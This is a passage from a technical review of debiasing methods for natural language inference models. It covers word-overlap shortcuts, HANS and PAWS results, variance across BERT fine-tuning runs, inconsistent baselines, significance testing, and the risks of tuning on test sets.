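They set *p*(*y* | *B*) to be equal for all labels. Averaged over all possible values of *R*, the model then also gives every label the same probability given *B*, so *B* alone does not help it predict the label.

As expected, this model did no worse on pairs where overlap is misleading (65.6%) than on MNLI's development set as a whole (63.7%). But an ordinary model scored 79.7% and 86.4%, so the model without the shortcut was 14 points worse even on the misleading pairs. Asael and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of generating text, which forces the model to learn much that is irrelevant to the label. Further training as an ordinary classifier closed most of the gap, but also made the model rely somewhat more on the shortcut. Their result shows that a model can rely less on a shortcut without being better at inference.

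### Removing one shortcut at a time

Debiasing against one shortcut can even make a model more vulnerable to another. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this with a simple linear model. Let *s*₀ be the strength of the legitimate evidence and *sⱼ* the strength of shortcut *j*. The model classifies an example correctly if

*s*₀ + (sum of *sⱼ* for shortcuts that point to the right label) − (sum of *sⱼ* for those that point to the wrong one) > 0.

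Suppose a model adds up legitimate evidence of strength 1, word overlap of strength 2 and a cue in the hypothesis of strength 1.5, subtracting any that mislead, and is right when the total is positive. If only overlap is misleading, the total is 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5, and the model is right only because of the hypothesis cue. Removing that cue lowers the total to 1 − 2 = −1, and the model is wrong. When both shortcuts mislead, removing the cue raises the total from −2.5 to −1, so the worst case improves even as other cases get worse. Removing both shortcuts leaves a total of 1 for every pair.

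Alavi confirmed the effect with pictures of cats and dogs that carried eight planted marks, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. Randomising four of the marks in training lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3% on pictures where at least one of the other four was misleading. Accuracy fell significantly on 11 of the 15 groups of such pictures and improved on none.

The experiment with text is less convincing. A language model rewrote MNLI pairs in 12 ways that should preserve the label, such as making the hypothesis longer or adding a negation. One of the methods compared repeatedly found the kind of rewrite that changed BERT's answers most and trained BERT to resist it. Accuracy on HANS fell from 59.0% to 56.6% after the first step, which targeted longer hypotheses, but was 62.3% after six steps.

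Alavi interprets the dip as the same effect, but the recovery may be due to more training. The six steps took 10,000 to 12,000 training updates in total. PEEL, the paper's proposed method, scored 57.2% after 4,000 updates and 62.4% after 12,000. Training on all 12 kinds of rewriting without any selection scored 59.4% after 4,000 and at least 63.3% after 12,000. At most 2.1% of the rewritten pairs combined full overlap with non-entailment, so none of these methods directly trained BERT on what HANS tests.

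### Several tests at once

The same paper reports one of the few recent comparisons of debiased models on several tests. In the table, "Changed answers" is the share of BERT's answers that changed when the language model rewrote a pair, so lower is better. "Other shortcuts" is the average accuracy on the three parts of Shortcut Suite that don't come from HANS. One adds irrelevant negations, one adds irrelevant text and one imitates the style of the Bible. These averages are calculated from the published ones, assuming that the published averages give the suite's six shortcut sets equal weight.

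| Training | MNLI | HANS | Other shortcuts | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 59.0% | 67.8% | 10.9% |
| Product of experts, HANS features | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.0% | 11.8% |
| Product of experts, weak learner | 82.5% | 59.8% | 66.4% | 12.6% |
| JTT | 79.7% | 58.3% | 63.1% | 15.2% |
| All 12 kinds of rewriting | 84.5% | 64.7% | 68.1% | 8.8% |

With features designed for HANS, product of experts gained almost 11 points on HANS and practically nothing on the other shortcuts. Its answers also changed slightly more often after rewriting. Its published average on Shortcut Suite rose by 5.5 points, but half of that average comes from HANS pairs, so the rise is not evidence of broad improvement. Even on HANS, the model did not get better at separating entailed from non-entailed pairs. Its calculated d′, which measures that separation, went from 1.2 to 1.1, and its calculated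 accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98.0% to 81.1%.

Two other recent papers offer more support for carry-over. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the researchers trained a small model called ELECTRA on SNLI and tested it on several sets of 200 to 500 examples. Product of experts helped with negation, paraphrase and word overlap, but not with numerical reasoning. They also found that the debiased and ordinary models made similar errors on negation and overlap, so debiasing reduced the number of these errors more than it changed their kind.

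*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) tests a method that mixes the representations of typical training examples with those of counterexamples that have the same label. The researchers removed from MNLI all entailed pairs with high overlap and all contradictions with a negation in the hypothesis. On the remaining data, the method scored 65.3% on MNLI and 71.9% on HANS, compared with 58.9% and 54.3% for ordinary training. The method evidently helps even without these two shortcuts. However, removing the high-overlap entailed pairs makes high overlap predict non-entailment, and the method may have gained by correcting this new shortcut.

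Models that do well on HANS don't always do well on PAWS, even though both datasets target word overlap. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) gives scores on both for seven language models fine-tuned on 32 SNLI examples, without debiasing. OPT 13B had the highest score on HANS (57.1%) and OLMo 2 32B the highest on PAWS (57.0%), and the two scores were uncorrelated across the seven models. Most scores were close to chance, which makes a correlation less likely to appear, but it would still be unwise to predict a PAWS score from a HANS score.

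### What a general gain would look like

A higher score on non-entailed HANS pairs fits every explanation of what debiasing does. Other measurements would tell the explanations apart:

| Measurement | Model answers "no" more often everywhere | Model relies less on overlap | Model is better at inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, non-entailed | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| HANS, entailed | Falls | May fall | Holds or rises |
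| Entailed pairs with few shared words | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Tests of unrelated shortcuts | One label rises, the other falls | Little change | Both labels rise |
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | Falls | May fall slightly | Holds or rises |

The third row is the most useful because the first two explanations predict opposite results there, and researchers already have the data to check them. Checking the fourth row requires an independent dataset such as WANLI, with accuracy reported for each label.

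None of the debiasing methods has yet shown the full pattern in the last column. Training on all 12 kinds of rewriting comes fairly close. It preserved BERT's MNLI accuracy and raised accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 20.0% to 31.7%, with almost no loss on entailed ones. But BERT hardly improved on the unrelated shortcuts. Rewriting pairs did change its answers less often after training, but those rewrites were of the same 12 kinds it had trained on.

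## Whether gains exceed noise and selection on the test set

A debiased model can also beat an ordinary one by luck, or because researchers used the test set to choose its settings. Most published gains on HANS are between 4 and 8 points, and two ordinary copies of BERT trained on the same data can differ by that much.

### One hundred runs of the same model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the output layer. All the runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs on average. They differed far more on the non-entailed half of HANS, where accuracy in percent was as follows.

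| Non-entailed pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, all | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Overlap: subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Overlap: prepositional phrases | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Overlap: passives | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Subsequence, all | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent, all | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

In the original HANS results, BERT scored 0% on passives and 0% on swapped subjects and objects. The score on passives is typical of the model, but its accuracy on swapped subjects and objects ranges from 0% to 66%.

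The non-entailed overlap pairs are a sixth of HANS, so a standard deviation of 12 points on them shifts the overall score by about 2 points. Part of this variation comes from differences in the models' threshold for predicting entailment. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, which examined the same 100 models, reports that runs with higher accuracy on non-entailed pairs tended to have lower accuracy on entailed ones. Debiasing can make the threshold even less stable. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, the standard deviation of accuracy on entailed pairs was 0.6 points for ordinary BERT and 8.1 points with product of experts, over six runs each.

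### Why near-identical pairs make a score unstable

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, traced this instability to the similarity of the test pairs. Let *Cᵢ* be 1 if a run gets pair *i* right and 0 if it doesn't. Across runs, the variance of the accuracy on *N* pairs is

Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) Σ Var(*Cᵢ*) + (2/*N*²) Σ Cov(*Cᵢ*, *Cⱼ*),

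where the second sum covers every combination of two different test pairs. The first term measures how much individual answers change between runs, and the second measures whether they change together.

Over ten runs of BERT, the standard deviation of the score on HANS was 1.51 points. It would have been 0.10 if the answers to different pairs had varied independently. On MNLI's development set, the corresponding figures were 0.24 and 0.18. With independent answers, the variance of the score is inversely proportional to the number of pairs, so the score on HANS's 30,000 pairs was only about as stable as a score on 130 independent pairs would be (30,000 × 0.10² / 1.51²).

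Pairs from the same template tended to change together, and some from different templates did too. The most closely linked pairs were "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited", which entails that the author encouraged the lawyer, and "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager", which does not entail that they supported the manager. Their covariance was 0.278, which is the value over ten runs when BERT gets both pairs right in five runs and both wrong in the other five.

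Generating more pairs from the same templates would therefore help little. Zhou and colleagues recommend more varied test sentences and several runs of every model.

### Two regions of the loss surface

Some of the difference between runs comes from where training ends up. A network's loss surface assigns a loss to every possible setting of its parameters, much as a map assigns a height to every place. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* compares two trained models with parameters θ₁ and θ₂ by moving between them in a straight line,

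θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α between 0 and 1,

and measuring the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs along the way. A rise in the loss means that a ridge separates the two models.

The researchers measured the ridges between all 100 models and found two groups, with low ridges inside each group and higher ones between them. The 12 models in the smaller group averaged 9.6% on the non-entailed overlap pairs of HANS, while the other 88 averaged 30.1%. On MNLI the groups differed by only half a point. The smaller group seems to treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words, and the larger one seems to use some syntax.

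More training doesn't reliably move a model into the better region. In a similar experiment on QQP, models near the boundary drifted towards the larger group, but those well inside either group moved further into it.

If 12% of runs end up in the worse region, a study with three runs has about a one in three chance of including at least one of them. But which region a run ends up in accounts for only about 30% of the variance on these pairs, as calculated from the group averages, and the standard deviation within the larger group is still 11 points.

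In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) located the difference inside the network. They took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on these HANS pairs and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. Joining a good model to a bad one barely lowered MNLI accuracy if the cut was early, but lowered it a lot if the cut was in the last quarter of the layers. Two models from the same group could be joined at any layer without a large drop. The good and bad runs therefore seem to compute much the same features but differ in how their last layers use them.

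The two regions may be specific to certain models and tests. RoBERTa models did not form clear groups. On the Quora part of PAWS, the two groups of QQP models differed by only 1.2 points of F1, although the regions were just as distinct.

### Baselines that differ by more than the gains

Papers also report different scores for ordinary BERT. In *Guide the Learner*, Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023) reran the published code for several debiasing methods and ran their own baseline. The table compares that baseline with others for BERT-base after ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI.

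| Source | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rajič and colleagues, with early stopping | 52.2% |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | 52.4% |
| Tu and colleagues, baseline for comparison | 53.8% |
| *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, mean of 100 runs | 56.7% |
| Alavi | 59.0% |
| Utama and colleagues | 61.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 61.6% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 61.9% |
| Tu and colleagues, 20 epochs | 62.5% |
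| Modarressi and colleagues | 62.9% |
| Rajaee and colleagues | 63.9% |
| Rajič and colleagues, without early stopping | 64.8% |

The spread of 12.6 points exceeds every gain from the debiasing methods of 2019 and 2020. The lowest and highest figures come from the same researchers, who changed only the rule for ending training. Training length does not fully explain the spread, because the 100 models and those of Modarressi and colleagues all trained for three epochs, yet their averages are 6 points apart. Their learning rates (2 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵) and software also differed.

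A low baseline makes a method look better. Product of experts gained 11.4 points in the 2026 study by Ravuru and Srivastava, but the debiased BERT scored 63.8%, almost exactly the same as Rajaee and colleagues' ordinary BERT. Confidence regularization gained 8.0 points over the baseline in its own paper, but 4.3 points when Rajič and colleagues compared the same published score with their stronger baseline.

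### What happens when someone else runs the code

Modarressi and colleagues ran each method six times, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives gains in points, and its margins are standard errors of the difference, calculated from the paper's standard deviations. The symmetric FEVER results are for the first version of the dataset.

| Method | HANS, published | HANS, rerun | Symmetric FEVER, published | Symmetric FEVER, rerun |
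|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 4.4 | 0.8 ± 1.3 | 9.8 | 7.8 ± 0.8 |
| Debiased focal loss, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 7.4 | 3.3 ± 1.6 | 7.5 | 8.6 ± 0.8 |
| Product of experts with a weak learner, *Learning from others' mistakes* | 6.3 | 5.2 ± 1.3 | 4.9 | 6.2 ± 1.3 |

On HANS, the first gain disappears, the second is borderline and the third remains. On symmetric FEVER, all three gains are much larger than variation between runs would produce. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 0.2 points across four runs for debiased focal loss on HANS, but it was 2.8 points in the new runs.

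The size of the gain on symmetric FEVER is less certain. Three papers report that product of experts raised accuracy on the first version from 56.5% to 66.25%, from 57.9% to 61.7%, and from 55.1% to 59.95%. The details of the method differ between papers. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained a claim-only model together with the main one, while *Learning from others' mistakes* used a separately trained TinyBERT that also took the evidence as input. Modarressi and colleagues tried both kinds of bias-only model with a mixture of product of experts and the ordinary loss. Accuracy was 65.2% with the claim-only model and 62.6% with TinyBERT, a difference of about two standard errors. They also replaced the bracket codes in the FEVER texts, which BERT's vocabulary lacks, with ordinary brackets. Together, these results support only a rough estimate of the gain, somewhere between 4 and 10 points.

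In the reruns, product of experts from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues averaged 84.43% on FEVER, a little below the baseline. The reruns therefore also suggest that the disputed score is 84.46%, not 86.46%.

Modarressi and colleagues' method relies less on product of experts when the main model and the bias-only model base their answers on different words. It scored 67.0% on symmetric FEVER, compared with 65.2% without this adjustment. The 1.8-point difference has a standard error of 1.2 points, so it could easily be noise.

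Results conflict more sharply for product of experts with a hypothesis-only model. He et al. found that it greatly improved BERT's separation of the overlap pairs in HANS, the best evidence that debiasing does more than move the threshold. When Karimi Mahabadi et al. debiased BERT against hypothesis cues, its overall HANS score fell from 61.9% to 60.4%. The training differed, so this isn't an exact replication, but it makes the earlier result harder to rely on.

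### Sampling error

Even if training always produced the same model, its score would depend on which test pairs the researchers collected. For *n* independent pairs and an accuracy of *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). BERT's 34% on the 677 Quora pairs of PAWS has a standard error of 1.8 points. The gains of more than 20 points on these pairs are much larger than that, though this doesn't show what caused them.

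Symmetric FEVER's pairs come in groups that share claims and evidence. If the errors within a group of *m* pairs have an average correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). For the 717 new pairs in the first version, the simple formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points at 60% accuracy. If a model got each group entirely right or entirely wrong, the standard error would be 3.2 points, because there are only 239 groups. The correlation can also be negative. A model that looks only at the claim makes errors that partly cancel within a group, so its score varies less than the simple formula implies.

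Schuster and colleagues' phrase reweighting produced the first reported gain on this set, from 58.3% to 61.6%. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is 2.6 points, so a gain of 3.3 points would not be significant.

But both models answered the same pairs, and a paired test uses this. It ignores the pairs that both models got right or both got wrong. If *b* is the number that only the debiased model got right, and *c* the number that only the ordinary one got right, McNemar's test uses

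*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

A gain of 3.3 points on 717 pairs means that *b* − *c* is about 24. The gain is significant at the 5% level if *z* is at least 1.96, which requires *b* + *c*, the number of pairs that exactly one model got right, to be no more than about 150, or 21% of the pairs. Readers cannot check this from the two accuracies alone, and a proper test would also have to treat each group as a unit.

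A paired test compares two trained models, so it doesn't account for how much each training method's results vary between runs. Five further runs of ordinary BERT on this set had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.3 points for the difference between two single runs. The 3.3-point gain could therefore be luck. The larger gains in the six-run comparison are much less likely to be.

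### Choosing settings on the test set

HANS has no official development set. Ordinary MNLI pairs are a poor substitute, because Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on HANS rose and fell during training with little relation to accuracy on MNLI. Researchers must therefore either fix their settings in advance or choose them using HANS results.

Some researchers tuned their methods on HANS itself, as Clark and colleagues did for their entropy penalty. To compare on equal terms, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues then tried five values of γ for debiased focal loss and picked the one that did best on HANS, which raised their score from 69.3% to 72.0%. They reported both figures and marked the second as tuned. Rajič and colleagues also tuned γ on HANS, citing these precedents.

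Selection can produce a gain without any debiasing. Zhou and colleagues split HANS at random and used 80% of it to choose a checkpoint of ordinary BERT. Accuracy on the other 20% was 64.3%, compared with 61.6% when they chose the checkpoint on MNLI. The 2.7-point gain is not luck, because they measured it on pairs that were not used to choose the checkpoint, but those pairs came from the same templates as the ones that were. A method can gain this much from access to HANS labels alone.

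If researchers choose settings and test them on the same pairs, luck also raises the reported score. Suppose several settings are equally good and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of five single runs will then be about 1.7 points above the true average, and the best of 24 about 2.9 points above it. Averaging several runs per setting reduces this effect, so luck probably explains only part of the gain from tuning γ.

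A separate development set removes this second problem but not the first. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on 12 other datasets, choosing the strength of debiasing on held-out data from each one. For the two MNLI development sets, they chose it on one and tested on the other. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 3.8 points on the other ten datasets. These gains are evidence of some transfer, but repeating them on a new task would require labeled examples from that task.

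### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being good when people make it their target. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that this happened to VQA-CP, a test of answering questions about pictures. Its builders rearranged an existing dataset so that answers common for a type of question in training are rare in the test. If most training questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes", most such test questions have the answer "no". A model that ignores the picture and gives the most common training answer does badly.

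Researchers who know this can exploit it. Teney and colleagues wrote a program that uses only the first few words of a question and picks an answer at random, favoring answers that were rare in training. It got 83% of the yes/no questions right, while the best published method in their comparison got 73%. On ordinary held-out yes/no questions, the program got 55%. They also took a normally trained model and blocked its top answer, which raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 43% to 82%.

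They found that most published methods relied on knowing how the test was built, and that many used the test set to choose settings. Researchers also measured ordinary accuracy on a copy of the model retrained on more balanced data, which hid the loss in ordinary accuracy. An out-of-distribution test is meant to imitate not knowing how new data will differ, and these practices remove that uncertainty.

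How far the argument applies to sentence pairs depends on the test. Always giving the opposite of the shortcut's answer gains nothing on HANS, but on the Quora part of PAWS it scores about twice as high as ordinary BERT. It doesn't help on Symmetric FEVER when the full groups of four are scored. But if the scores on the first version leave out the original pairs, reversing the usual label of every claim could give 67%, as much as the best debiased models score. Those models can't only be reversing labels, since they also score around 85% on FEVER itself, but partial reversal could be raising their scores.

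Debiasing papers usually avoid the retraining problem because they test the same trained model on both MNLI and HANS, or on both FEVER and symmetric FEVER. They are more open to the objection about known construction, since several bias-only models use features taken from the HANS shortcuts. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' bias-only model even treats neutral and contradiction alike, as HANS does. The objection applies less to methods that find the easy examples automatically, as long as researchers don't tune them on HANS.

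### Reporting that would settle whether a gain is real

The number of runs should depend on the size of the gain. Modarressi and colleagues found that the scores of ordinary BERT on HANS had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gain requires about seven runs of each method, and a 2-point gain requires almost 30. Many papers use three to six runs.

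The ordinary model should be trained and tuned as carefully as the debiased one, with the same number of epochs and the same search over settings. Another useful check, from Teney and colleagues, is to vary the strength of the debiasing and see whether the gain varies with it. Researchers should also report which data they used to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. The second version of symmetric FEVER already has a separate development half for this. For HANS, researchers could choose settings on some templates and test on others, so that the final score covers only constructions that played no part in the choice.

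The most useful addition would be to publish every run's probabilities for every test pair. Other researchers could then run paired tests, treat related pairs as groups, analyze the two labels separately and compare models at any threshold, without retraining anything.
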